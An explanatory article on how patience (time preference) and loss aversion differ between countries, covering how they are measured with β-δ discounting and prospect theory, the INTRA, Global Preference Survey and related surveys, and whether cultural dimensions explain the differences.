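# Differences between countries in time preference and loss aversion, and whether culture explains them

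## What time preference and loss aversion are, and how surveys measure them

Time preference is how strongly a person prefers to have money or goods now rather than later. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists and psychologists use the two to explain how much people save, whether they stay in school and whether they buy shares. Researchers have surveyed people in dozens of countries about both, and the average answers differ between countries. Some researchers attribute the differences to culture, while others point to income, inflation or how far people can trust that a payment promised in a year will arrive. Far more of this research covers time preference than loss aversion, so there is less evidence on how loss aversion differs between countries.

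Researchers have to convert survey answers into numbers before they can compare countries, and the numbers depend on the formula they use as well as on the answers.

### Time preference

Suppose a tax office offers a choice between a $100 refund today and $110 in a year. Someone who takes the $100 needs a return of more than 10% a year to accept the delay. The discount rate is the lowest yearly return that would persuade a person to wait. People with a high discount rate are less patient, meaning less willing to wait.

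The oldest and simplest model, constant discounting, has every year of waiting shrink the value of money by the same proportion:

value today of $x in t years = δ^t × x

The discount factor δ (delta) usually lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, $100 is worth $90 today if it is paid in one year, $81 if paid in two years and about $35 if paid in ten. The corresponding discount rate is 1/δ − 1, or about 11% a year.

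People's answers often don't fit a single yearly discount factor δ. For example, a woman might say that $200 in one year, or $1,276 in ten years, would be exactly as good as $100 now. Her first answer gives δ = 0.5, since a year's wait halves the value of money for her. At that rate, she would need $102,400 in ten years ($100 doubled ten times), about 80 times what she named. Her second answer gives δ ≈ 0.78.

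The β-δ model deals with this by adding one number. It leaves money received today at full value and discounts everything else like this:

value today of $x in t years = β × δ^t × x, for t of one year or more

The new factor β (beta) applies once to any future amount, however far off it is. Her two answers now give two equations with two unknowns:

100 = β × δ × 200

100 = β × δ^10 × 1,276

Setting the right-hand sides equal eliminates β and gives δ^9 = 200/1,276, so δ = (200/1,276)^(1/9) ≈ 0.81. Substituting this into the first equation gives β = 100/(0.81 × 200) ≈ 0.61. Both values are close to the medians in the INTRA survey of university students in 53 countries, discussed in a later section.

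δ is her long-term discount factor, the weight she puts on next year relative to this year when both lie in the future. At 0.81 it corresponds to a discount rate of about 23% a year, which is steep but a long way from the 100% that her first answer seemed to imply. β measures present bias, the extra weight on the immediate present. A β of 1 would mean no present bias at all, and the model would collapse back into constant discounting. Her 0.61 means that money loses 39% of its value the moment it stops being available today, before the yearly discount has even begun.

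Present bias can reverse a person's choice as the payments get closer, which cannot happen under constant discounting. If the same woman is offered $100 now or $150 in a year, the later sum is worth 0.61 × 0.81 × 150, or about $74, to her, so she takes the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 in ten years and $150 in eleven, β applies equally to both and drops out. She compares 100 with 0.81 × 150 ≈ 122 and chooses to wait for the $150. When the ten years are up, she will prefer the immediate $100. Present bias is the usual explanation for why some people sincerely plan every year to start saving the next year, but keep putting it off.

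The arithmetic above treats $200 as worth exactly twice as much as $100. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of the field, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) call questions of this type "money earlier or later" questions and note that they directly measure a required rate of return on money. Estimating how a person weighs her own well-being now against later takes a further assumption about how well-being depends on money, and that assumption matters moderately here. If the value of money is proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.88 (a curve that comes up again below), the same answers of $200 and $1,276 give δ ≈ 0.83 and β ≈ 0.65. Cohen and colleagues also argue that these choices partly reflect things other than time preference, which is a bigger problem when respondents live in different economies.

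### Loss aversion

Losing a $50 note usually spoils an evening more than finding one improves it. l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) trace this observation in economics to Harry Markowitz in 1952. It became famous through prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have at the moment, and the theory multiplies the value of a loss by a factor λ (lambda). If λ is 1, losses and gains weigh the same, and if λ is 2, a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain.

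Suppose a man will accept a coin flip that may lose him $25 only if the other side of the coin wins him at least $50. At that point the flip is exactly as good to him as not playing, which has value zero:

0.5 × 50 − λ × 0.5 × 25 = 0

This gives λ = 2 if value is linear in money, so that each extra dollar counts as much as the last. Kahneman and Tversky thought value was not linear. In their 1992 version of prospect theory, the value of a gain of x is x^0.88, which flattens a little as amounts grow, and losses follow the same curve multiplied by λ. The man's answer then gives λ = 50^0.88/25^0.88 = 2^0.88 ≈ 1.84, which is 8% lower even though his answer is the same.

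In prospect theory, people may also treat a 50% chance as if it were somewhat more or less than 50%, and may do so differently for chances of winning and chances of losing. If the man's weight on an even chance of losing is 10% higher than his weight on an even chance of winning, this explains part of his caution, and λ falls again to about 1.67. Many surveys assume that the two weights are equal.

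Only a mixed gamble, in which a person can either win or lose money, can measure loss aversion (λ). In a choice between a certain loss of $40 and an even chance of losing $100, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. In a choice between a sure gain and a gamble that pays something or nothing, λ does not appear. The Global Preference Survey (GPS), the largest survey of patience across countries, uses this last form for its risk question, so its risk data contain no information about loss aversion. This is one reason why there is much more cross-country evidence on patience than on loss aversion.

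For decades the standard estimate of λ was 2.25, the median from 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who made hypothetical choices for Tversky and Kahneman in three sessions. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. The median was 1.69 and the mean 1.97, and about 94% of the estimates were above 1. After adjusting for articles that reported several estimates, Brown and colleagues put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. Loss aversion on average looks well supported, but its size is less certain. Brown and colleagues also describe an earlier study that re-analysed the raw data of 17 articles with one common model and arrived at only 1.31.

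Researchers also disagree about how to define λ. The 1979 definition compares a loss with an equal gain at every possible amount, the 1992 one compares them at a single unit of money, and a later one compares the steepness of the value curve just below and just above zero. These definitions give the same λ when gains and losses follow the same curve. When the two curves bend by different amounts, λ depends on the unit of currency. If gains follow x^0.8 and losses follow x^0.9, the man in the earlier coin flip has a λ of 1.26 when the money is counted in dollars and 0.80 when it is counted in cents. The second value would mean that he minds losses less than he likes gains. This is a minor problem within a single laboratory but potentially a serious one when comparing countries with different currencies, so it is worth checking how λ was calculated before looking at the country averages.

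### The ways of asking

Both worked examples use a matching question, which asks for the amount that would make two options equally attractive. A single answer gives an exact figure, and two matching questions with different delays are enough to separate β from δ. The drawback is that people have to come up with the number themselves.

A price list has people choose, row by row, between a fixed option and one that changes. The questionnaire for *How to measure time preferences* includes a list about a tax bill, which people can settle by paying $300 immediately or a different amount in ten years. The later amount is $250 in the first row, then $475, $900, $1,750 and so on up to $85,000. Someone who would rather pay $900 later than $300 now, but would rather pay $300 now than $1,750 later, has a discount rate between about 12% and 19% a year. The list for loss aversion is similar. People accept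 or refuse a series of coin flips in which the possible loss or the possible win increases from row to row.

A staircase question is a short series of choices in which each answer sets the next offer. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, by Falk, Becker and colleagues, sets out the full GPS staircase, which opens with a choice between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months. A respondent who takes the money today next hears an offer of 185 euros, and one who agrees to wait hears 125. Suppose a respondent turns down 154, agrees to wait for 185, turns down 169, turns down 177 and agrees to wait for 181. Her five answers show that she needs between 177 and 181 euros to wait, a discount rate of a little under 80%, and she scores 10 on a scale from 1 to 32. The top score of 32 goes to anyone who would wait a year for 103 euros, and the bottom score of 1 to anyone who refuses even 215,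 so a respondent who needs 220 euros gets the same score as one who needs 2,000.

The interviewers ask about amounts in local currency that are roughly the same share of the country's median income as the euro amounts are in Germany. They also ask people to assume there is no inflation. Falk and colleagues added that instruction after trial interviews in which some people from countries with a history of high inflation said their answer would depend on prices, or that they would always take the money at once.

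The staircase can only measure the product of β and δ, because every offer involves the same 12-month delay. A respondent who needs 179 euros in 12 months to give up 100 euros today has β × δ ≈ 0.56. She could have strong present bias and a mild yearly discount, or no present bias and a steep yearly discount. Matching questions with delays of one and ten years can distinguish these cases. So a country's "patience" in one survey and its δ in another are related but different quantities.

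Self-assessments don't involve money or arithmetic. In the GPS, people also rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to give up something good today to benefit more from it later. The question is quick, and people who struggle with percentages can answer it. But people rate themselves against whatever standard they have in mind, so a 7 has no fixed meaning.

An incentivised experiment pays participants according to their choices, so a careless or boastful answer costs them money. Paying people over a year in dozens of countries is expensive and slow, and losses are hard to test because researchers generally have to give volunteers the money they might lose. Large surveys therefore tend to ask hypothetical questions and use experiments to choose which ones. Falk and colleagues had 409 German undergraduates make paid choices in a laboratory and then answer a long battery of survey questions,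 and kept the questions that together best predicted the paid choices. For patience, these were the staircase and the self-assessment. The GPS index puts both on a common scale and combines them using weights from the same German students, 0.71 for the staircase and 0.29 for the self-assessment.

The method of measurement affects the result. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) compared matching with two choice formats, price lists and staircases. Participants found the choice formats easier to understand, and their answers in those formats better predicted real behaviour such as smoking. However, the amounts on offer and the order in which they appeared affected the discount rates measured with these formats. Staircases had no consistent advantage over the simpler price lists.

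### What researchers mean by culture

In this literature, culture means the values and habits that a group shares and passes on. If people in a country demand high returns for waiting because prices there doubled last year, they are responding to circumstances, and the effect should fade once prices settle. Because culture is passed on, a cultural difference should outlast such circumstances and appear in children who never lived through them.

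Most comparisons of countries use vocabulary from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) defines culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. He holds that children absorb their basic values from their parents before the age of about ten, as their parents did, so national values take generations to change. He began with more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. Comparing individuals revealed little, but he found patterns in the average answers of whole countries and turned them into dimensions. There are now six, and countries are scored on each from 0 to 100.

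The table shows what a high score on each cultural dimension means, with one question researchers use to measure it. Five of the questions appear in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013). The question for long-term orientation comes from the 2008 version, as listed in UBC Sauder's *Values Survey Module (VSM)*.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Sample question |
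|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power expect and accept that others have much more | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? |
| Individualism | Ties are loose, and people look after themselves and their immediate family | In an ideal job, how important is enough time for your personal or home life? |
| Masculinity | Men's and women's emotional roles are distinct, and society prizes achievement and material success | In an ideal job, how important is recognition for good performance? |
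| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | How often do you feel nervous or tense? |
| Long-term orientation | People direct their efforts to the future and value thrift and perseverance | Should we honour our heroes of the past? (agreement counts toward a short-term orientation) |
| Indulgence | Society lets people gratify their desires and have fun | How important is it to you to keep time free for fun? |

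Some of these questions seem only loosely related to the dimension they measure, and each score combines several of them. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes how the 2013 version measures individualism with four questions about the ideal job, each answered from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). A country scores higher when its people care more about home life and interesting work, and lower when they care more about job security and having a job that family and friends respect. Each average answer has a weight of 35, so a half-point shift in the average answer on job security moves the country's individualism score by 17.5 points.

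Scores of this kind describe countries, and Hofstede warned repeatedly against using them to describe individuals. He also insisted on comparing matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He matched his own samples by surveying the staff of one company, and many later surveys have done so by using students. The INTRA survey, described in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2020), also used students, and it included Hofstede's questions and lottery questions about losses in the same questionnaire.

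## How much patience differs between countries

Three research teams each asked people in more than 50 countries to choose between money soon and more money later. All three found wide gaps between the most and least patient countries. But they used different amounts, delays and kinds of respondent, so the gaps can't be compared directly across surveys.

### University students: the INTRA survey

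In one question of the INTRA survey, students made a hypothetical choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Waiting a month would earn them 11.8%, or about 280% a year when compounded, far more than an ordinary savings account pays. A student who needed cash could, in principle, borrow it at credit-card rates, repay the loan from the $3,800 and still end up with more money. Many students chose the $3,400 anyway, though some may not have had access to such credit.

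In a 2011 working paper by Wang, Rieger and Hens, which covers 5,912 students in 45 countries, the share who chose to wait ranged from 8% in Nigeria to 89% in Germany. A single yes-or-no question can make differences between countries look larger than they are, because the answer shows only whether a person's required return is above or below 11.8% a month. If everyone in one country needed between 8% and 11% to wait, and everyone in another needed between 12% and 15%, the shares who wait would be 100% and 0%, although the required returns in the two countries differ by only four percentage points. The question also misses differences far from the threshold, since a person who needs 20% and a person who needs 200% give the same answer.

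Two matching questions, with delays of one year and ten years, gave finer results. In the 2011 paper, the median discount rate was 100% a year for the one-year delay and 29% a year for the ten-year delay, the same rates as the woman's in the earlier example.

Wang, Rieger and Hens then estimated present bias (β) and the long-term discount factor (δ) for groups of culturally similar countries. β varied widely between the groups, but δ hardly varied. The groups therefore differed mainly in how much extra weight students put on getting money immediately. When both payments were in the future, students across the groups discounted an extra year of delay at similar rates.

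An invented pair of countries shows what this pattern implies. Both have a δ of 0.81, but β is 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in one year that matches $100 now | $247 | $154 |
| Discount rate over one year | 147% | 54% |
| Amount in ten years that matches $100 now | $1,645 | $1,028 |
| Discount rate over ten years | 32% a year | 26% a year |

The countries look very different over one year but nearly the same over ten, because β applies only once and its effect is spread over the whole delay. Similarly, when Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016) published the 53-country survey in *How time preferences differ*, they reported that countries varied more over short delays than over long ones. They also found that students in every country discounted the immediate future more steeply than the distant future. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting,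 and the β-δ model represents it with a β below 1.

A low β can reflect doubt about being paid later as well as impulsiveness. A student who doubts that later payments will arrive will mark them all down by roughly the same factor, whatever the delay, and in the formula this looks the same as present bias. So β may differ between countries partly because trust in promises varies.

### Representative samples: the Global Preference Survey

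Students are a small and privileged part of the population, particularly in poor countries. Falk and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey of national samples of people aged 15 and over. Of the 76 countries, 25 are in Europe, 22 in Asia and the Pacific, 15 in the Americas and 14 in Africa. Together they account for about 90% of the world's population and income. The median sample was 1,000 people. China, India and Iran had about 2,500 each, and Haiti and Suriname had 504.

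In most countries, interviewers visited people at home. Falk and colleagues report that Gallup drew clusters of households, then sent interviewers along a random route within each cluster, with up to three attempts to reach a household. Within the household, the interviewer might pick the person with the most recent birthday rather than whoever opened the door. Gallup then weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country's population by gender, age and, where reliable figures existed, education or social status.

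Gallup's samples left out non-Arab residents of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, who are more than half of adults in the Emirates and about 20% in Saudi Arabia. They also left out regions with about 14% of the population in Jordan and 13% in Moldova. These gaps matter for individual countries but probably don't change the overall pattern.

Falk and colleagues rescaled the patience index, which combines the staircase with the self-assessment, so that the average person in the whole sample scores 0 and the standard deviation between individuals is 1. A country average of 0.5 therefore means that its people are, on average, half a standard deviation more patient than people in the sample as a whole. The regional averages are:

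| Region | Countries | Average patience |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | 0.73 |
| Western Europe | 11 | 0.49 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | 0.00 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | −0.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | −0.16 |
| South America (with other Latin American countries) | 13 | −0.21 |

The widest regional gap in patience, between the three English-speaking countries at the top and Latin America, is 0.94 standard deviations. Suppose answers follow a bell curve and people in both regions can take a payment now or wait for a larger one. If the larger payment is just enough to make someone halfway between the two regional averages wait, about 70% of people in the more patient region would wait, compared with 30% in the less patient one. The gap is about 17 times the average difference between men and women, which is 0.056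 standard deviations, with women slightly less patient.

In the table, patience differs mainly between Western Europe, North America and Australia and the other five regions, which lie within about a fifth of a standard deviation of each other. The 14 countries in the top two rows average about 0.54, and the other 62 average about −0.12. If every country counts equally, this split accounts for roughly half of the variation between countries. An explanation of national differences in patience therefore mainly has to explain why these 14 countries are more patient. They share high incomes, stable prices and much of their history, among other things, so it is hard to tell which of these matters.

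According to Our World in Data's *Which are the most patient countries in the world?*, Sweden is the most patient country, followed by the Netherlands and the United States, and Nicaragua is the least patient, below Rwanda and Georgia. Country averages range from about half a standard deviation below the world mean to about one above it. Falk and colleagues note that the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and that the Scandinavian countries score particularly high. Most of East and South Asia is relatively impatient, except China, Japan and South Korea.

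Age complicates the comparison with INTRA. In the rich countries of the OECD, patience rises into middle age and then falls, while elsewhere it falls steadily with age. A survey of people around 20 should therefore find a smaller gap between rich and poorer countries than a survey of all ages would, but INTRA still found a very large one. Its students in poorer countries may also differ from other young people there in ways that widen or narrow the gap.

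### How much of the variation lies between countries

Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 possible pairs of the 76 countries and found that 83% differed in patience at the 1% significance level. This high share mostly reflects the size of the samples, so it is weaker evidence that nationality matters than it seems. With 1,000 people in each country, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations is enough to reach 1% significance, and nobody would notice a difference that small from meeting a few people from each country.

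Falk and colleagues estimate that 13.5% of the variation in patience scores lies between countries and the other 86.5% between people in the same country. The typical gap in patience between two strangers from different countries is therefore only about 8% wider than the gap between two strangers from the same country. Patience still has the highest between-country share of the six traits in the survey, where the average share is about 10%.

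That figure understates the role of countries, because survey answers are noisy. A respondent may misunderstand an offer or answer differently on another day. Such errors add to the variation between individuals but largely cancel out in an average of 1,000 people. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the share by the proportion of the variation that is real, which they usually estimate by asking the same people twice and correlating the two sets of answers. For single questions like these the correlation is typically 0.5 to 0.6, which would raise the between-country share of patience to between 23% and 27%. Even at 0.33, which Falk and colleagues call very conservative, the share would be about 41%. It is therefore quite safe to say that people differ more within countries than between them, but the exact ratio depends on an estimate of noise that nobody has made separately for each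 of the 76 countries.

Technical problems affect the scores for Vietnam and Iran. In Vietnam, one of the later amounts in the staircase was wrong for the 676 of 1,000 respondents who had reached the bottom quarter of the scale. Falk and colleagues gave all of them a score of 4.5, the midpoint of that quarter. In Iran, all the amounts in the questionnaire were ten times the intended size, and this could not be corrected. People tend to be more patient when sums are large, so Iran's score may be somewhat too high.

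A more general concern is that the interview method differed between countries. Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 18 countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, and face to face in Nicaragua, Rwanda and Georgia. The telephone countries include nearly all of Western Europe, so the country averages alone can't show whether people sound more patient on the telephone. Gallup also used the telephone in Iran, Japan and South Korea, and none of them ranked among the ten most patient countries. This suggests that the method is not the main reason for the ranking, though it could still contribute.

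### Five ways of being inconsistent

The GPS staircase covers one delay and one size of payment, and offers only gains. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a wider set of choices. The first choice was between about 10% of an average household's monthly income now and 10% more than that in a year. In the United States this meant $500 now or $550 later. Anyone who took the $500 was next offered $600 for waiting, and then $750. Anyone who chose to wait was offered smaller delayed amounts of $510 and $505. Participants then answered the same questions about paying money, and about gains ten times as large.

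The remaining choices tested for five anomalies, which are patterns that a person with one constant discount rate would not show:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Absolute magnitude | Taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but waiting a year for $5,500 when the alternative is $5,000 now |
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choosing to pay $500 now over paying $550 in a year |
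| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Refusing to wait a year for an extra $50, but also refusing to give up $50 to get a $550 payment a year early |
| Present bias | Taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one year |
| Subadditivity | Discounting more steeply over two separate 12-month periods than over the same 24 months taken as one |

Ruggeri and colleagues combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 19, where a higher score means less patience. A person who always waited for gains and paid early would score 0, and one who always took gains at once and put off payments would score 19. The country means averaged 10.3 and ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. The researchers estimated that the mean of another similar country would probably fall between 6.8 and 13.8, so Argentina's is unusually high. They also found that very high inflation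 goes with a strong preference for immediate gains.

Ruggeri and colleagues report that differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. The GPS figure is lower, at 13.5%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that countries differ less on the GPS measure. Ruggeri and colleagues' score adds up many choices, so it contains less noise than the GPS measure, which combines a short staircase and one self-assessment. Less noise raises the share of variation that lies between countries. After correction for noise, the GPS figure is similar.

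The anomalies differed even less between countries. The between-country share was 2% for absolute magnitude and 8% for present bias, the highest of the five. At least one anomaly appeared in 54% of participants. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, at 40.1% of participants, and ranked first in 49 of the 61 countries. Absolute magnitude appeared in 13.8% of participants and subadditivity in 10.7%, though subadditivity ranged from 2.7% in Lebanon to 20.7% in New Zealand. Gain–loss asymmetry doesn't measure loss aversion (λ) here, because the survey's payment questions are not mixed gambles.

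The two surveys report different results on present bias, but they measured it differently. Wang and colleagues found it in every country and saw large differences in β, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues found it in only a minority of participants and saw little difference between countries. Wang and colleagues calculated β from the amounts that students named, and it falls below 1 whenever a student asks for a higher yearly return over one year than over ten. Ruggeri and colleagues counted only people who switched from the earlier to the later payment when both moved a year into the future. Someone impatient enough to choose the earlier payment both times never switches, and so does not count as present-biased. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that this is why people in worse financial circumstances sometimes show fewer anomalies. A low rate of anomalies in a country therefore does not show that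 its people are patient.

The survey is also less precise than its number of countries suggests. The median country sample was 209 people, 46 of the 61 countries reached their target size, and some samples were more nationally representative than others. The gain questions stop at a 50% return, so a person who needs 60% to wait a year and one who needs 300% give identical answers. The median INTRA student, who needed 100%, would have taken the immediate money all three times. On the GPS staircase, where offers go up to 115%, she would have scored 5 out of 32. Ruggeri and colleagues accepted this loss of detail because they cared more about whether the anomalies exist everywhere than about each person's exact threshold.

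### Combining the surveys

Each survey misses many countries, so researchers have tried to merge them. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) combined ten measures from six studies into one index for 117 countries and regions. The measures include the INTRA and GPS results, questions on long-term orientation from the World Values Survey (an international survey of attitudes), and a "pace of life" score based on walking speed, the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal service. The researchers put all ten on a common scale, then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single dimension that best accounts for how the measures vary together.

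That dimension captured 31% of the variation in the ten measures. The rest has other causes, including noise and differences between the questions. The INTRA choice between this month and next month and the GPS patience index contributed most to the dimension. The INTRA and GPS country averages correlate at 0.63 across the 40 countries that both surveys cover, though how far such agreement can be trusted is a separate question.

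In *Universal Time Preference*, the working-paper version by Rieger, Wang and Hens, the index is highest in the English-speaking countries and in Central and Northern Europe. South and East Asia score medium to high, while South America, Southern Europe and Africa score low. The Middle East and Eastern Europe are mixed. The GPS regional averages treat Western Europe as one block, so they cannot show the low scores in Southern Europe.

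In the working paper, Rieger and colleagues also warn against using the index to rank countries. Some countries have data from only one of the six studies. When a country has several measures, an odd result in one partly cancels out, but a country with a single measure keeps its odd result in full, so countries with little data tend to end up at the top or bottom of the list. Rieger and colleagues attach a reliability weight to each country and recommend using the data only for statistical analysis.

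Most recently, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the main international data sets in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* and merged them into a new one, the Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences data (SWAP). According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary on their research network's blog, SWAP covers 116 countries, 40 more than the GPS, and its sources include the GPS and the World Values Survey. Becker and colleagues find broadly similar patterns of patience and risk-taking across the world in the different data sets, with some systematic differences that depend on how researchers measured them. Average patience is again higher in countries with higher national income.

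According to the blog summary, country rankings are remarkably stable across surveys with representative samples, so the differences between countries are not an artefact of survey design or of how people in each culture read the questions. Stable rankings do make it unlikely that the differences are random noise or a quirk of one questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence about how people read the questions. If respondents in a country with unreliable banks hear "money in 12 months" as "money I may never see", they will probably hear it that way in every survey, which would also keep the ranking stable. Five of the six authors also designed the GPS, one of the main sources of the combined data, so SWAP is not an independent check on it.

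The choice of questions to merge matters too. The World Values Survey asks whether thrift is an especially important quality for children to learn at home. Falk and colleagues found that the answers have almost no relation to GPS patience, with a correlation of 0.09 across 60 countries, so the question appears to be a poor proxy for patience.

### Where the surveys agree

The survey results are most consistent at the ends of the scale. Western and Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries are at the patient end of the GPS and the 117-country index, and Germany is at the top of the 2011 INTRA results. Ruggeri and colleagues likewise found stronger preferences for delayed gains in richer regions. Sub-Saharan African and Latin American countries are near the impatient end, with Nigeria last in INTRA, Nicaragua and Rwanda last in the GPS, and Argentina last in the 2022 survey. The results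 are less consistent for the middle of the scale and for Japan, which is the most patient country in the 2022 survey but outside the GPS top ten. This is possibly because the 2022 score also counts a willingness to pay early as patience, while the GPS has no questions about payments.

No survey found a country where people on the whole value money next year as much as money today. Students in all 53 INTRA countries discounted the near future more steeply than the far future, and Ruggeri and colleagues found each anomaly to some degree in all 61 countries they studied. Countries differ in how strong these shared tendencies are.

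The GPS and the 2022 survey also both found that most of the variation in patience is within countries. Scores varied widely even in the countries at the extremes, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points in Japan and 3.0 in Argentina. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in five Japanese participants was less patient than the worldwide average, and about one in ten Argentine participants was more patient.

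## How much loss aversion differs between countries

Because the Global Preference Survey contains no mixed gamble, most country figures for loss aversion (λ) come from two surveys of university students and one study of pension funds. The average λ is around 2 in all three, but which countries are above or below that average differs from study to study.

Brown and colleagues found an average λ of about 2, but their 607 estimates are little help in comparing countries. According to the blog Healthcare Economist (2024), 42% of the studies came from Europe and 30% from North America, which leaves 28% for the rest of the world. Brown and colleagues also tested whether features of a study's design explain why λ varies so much between studies, and found few strong effects. So we can't reliably correct a λ from a Danish laboratory and another from a Kenyan farm survey for method, then treat the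 remaining gap as a difference between Danes and Kenyans. A fair comparison needs one team to ask the same questions in every country.

### Hypothetical coin flips in 53 countries

Wang and colleagues measured loss aversion in the INTRA survey by asking students about two coin flips, one that could lose them $25 and one that could lose them $100. For each flip, students named the smallest win that would make it acceptable. The researchers set the amounts in local currency so that they meant about the same to students in every country. They then divided each answer by the possible loss and averaged the two ratios to get λ. A student who wants $50 to risk $25 and $220 to risk $100 has ratios of 2.0 and 2.2, so λ is 2.1.

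Loss aversion averaged about 2.0 across countries. Georgia's was by far the highest, at about 7.5, meaning a typical student there wanted a possible win of nearly $190 before risking $25. Luxembourg, Bosnia and Tanzania were close to 1, so students there asked for hardly more than they stood to lose. Eastern Europe had the highest values of any region and Africa the lowest.

Apart from the extremes, the differences were modest. *Loss Aversion around the World* (Xie, Hwang and Pantelous, 2017) compared its own estimates with the INTRA values for 25 countries, most of them rich. Those INTRA values had a mean of 2.01 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so if they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the countries lie between 1.6 and 2.4.

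Georgia's value is hard to interpret. The question was open-ended, so a student who dislikes gambling could write down any large number. The researchers therefore dropped the highest and lowest 5% of answers. *Uncertainty avoidance, loss aversion and stock market participation* (Rieger, 2020), a later paper based on the same data, also used each country's median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. Such answers are therefore unlikely to have produced the Georgian result. The timing of the Georgian survey may have contributed, and a later section covers this.

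Rieger's paper also offers some evidence that the country values are related to behaviour outside the questionnaire. Across the 23 countries with data on both, a smaller share of people tended to own stocks where the median λ was higher, as one would expect if loss-averse people avoid the stock market. The correlation was −0.51, and the link remained after adjusting for national income. However, in an online survey of 2,211 people from China, Taiwan, Japan, Vietnam, Germany and Estonia, λ explained only 0.2% of the variation in individuals' willingness to invest in stocks.

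### Paid gambles in 30 countries

INTRA's simple ratio counts all reluctance to take the coin flip as loss aversion. But a student may also refuse because she thinks she is unlucky, or because she dislikes gambles of any kind. To separate these motives, l'Haridon and Vieider ran the same paid experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries between September 2011 and October 2012 (*All over the map*, 2019). A student could expect to earn about €18, converted to local purchasing power, for a session of about an hour.

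Each student answered 28 sets of questions about gambles. Fourteen of the gambles offered only gains, thirteen only losses, and one mixed the two. For each gamble with only gains or only losses, the experimenters used a price list to find the sure amount that the student valued as much as the gamble. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and carried it out for real money. If it involved losses, they first gave the student enough to cover the largest possible loss.

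Suppose a student finds €8 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of winning €20. If value is linear in money, she gives the 50% chance of winning a weight of 8/20 = 0.40. Suppose she also finds a certain loss of €9 exactly as bad as an even chance of losing €20. Her weight on a 50% chance of losing is then 0.45. In the mixed gamble, the coin flip could win her €20 or lose her an amount that fell row by row from €20 to €3. If the most she would risk is €10, then

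0.40 × 20 − λ × 0.45 × 10 = 0

and λ is 8/4.5, or about 1.78. INTRA's method would have given 20/10 = 2. The difference comes from her unequal weights on winning and losing.

L'Haridon and Vieider fitted all the students' answers at once instead of solving this equation for each student. Their statistical model allows for mistakes and lets the weights and λ differ between countries. For the whole sample, λ was 1.94, and differences between countries accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in λ between students. It is fairer to compare this share with the noise-corrected figure for patience, 23% to 27%, than with the 13.5% in the GPS, because the model already separates out random errors in people's answers.

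*Supplement to "All over the map"* reports country values of λ from 1.47 in Germany to 2.88 in Nicaragua. The table shows seven of the 30 countries. The last column is calculated from the equation above and the estimated weights. All the values are for male students, whose λ differs little from women's in this model.

| Country | λ if value is linear in money | λ if value can curve | Largest loss accepted for an even chance of €20 |
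|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.47 | 1.11 | €12.10 |
| United States | 1.61 | 1.31 | €11.30 |
| Vietnam | 1.82 | 1.48 | €12.00 |
| India | 2.52 | 1.92 | €8.80 |
| Nigeria | 2.75 | 2.81 | €9.00 |
| United Kingdom | 2.86 | 2.25 | €8.90 |
| Nicaragua | 2.88 | 2.38 | €9.20 |

Countries differ less in behaviour than in λ. Nicaraguan students would risk about €9.20 to win €20, and American students about €11.30. By INTRA's method, that gives ratios of 2.2 and 1.8, a gap of 23%, whereas the gap in λ is 79%. The rest of the gap in λ comes from the gambles that offered only gains or only losses. Nicaraguan students gave an even chance of winning a weight of 0.57 and an even chance of losing a weight of 0.44. For Americans the two weights were 0.46 and 0.50. People as optimistic as the Nicaraguans should find a gamble that mixes gains and losses attractive, so when they turn it down, the equation gives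 them a high λ.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of two countries. Vietnamese students would risk more than American students, so they are less loss averse on INTRA's measure, but they are more loss averse on l'Haridon and Vieider's. Both calculations are correct, because INTRA's ratio measures how people treat a gamble with a possible loss, while λ in the fuller model measures only the part of that caution that remains after allowing for how they treat other gambles.

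Allowing the value of money to be curved lowers λ in every country except Nigeria but hardly changes the ranking. Across all 30 countries, the rank correlation between the two columns of λ is about 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. Guatemala moves the most, from 23rd to 14th.

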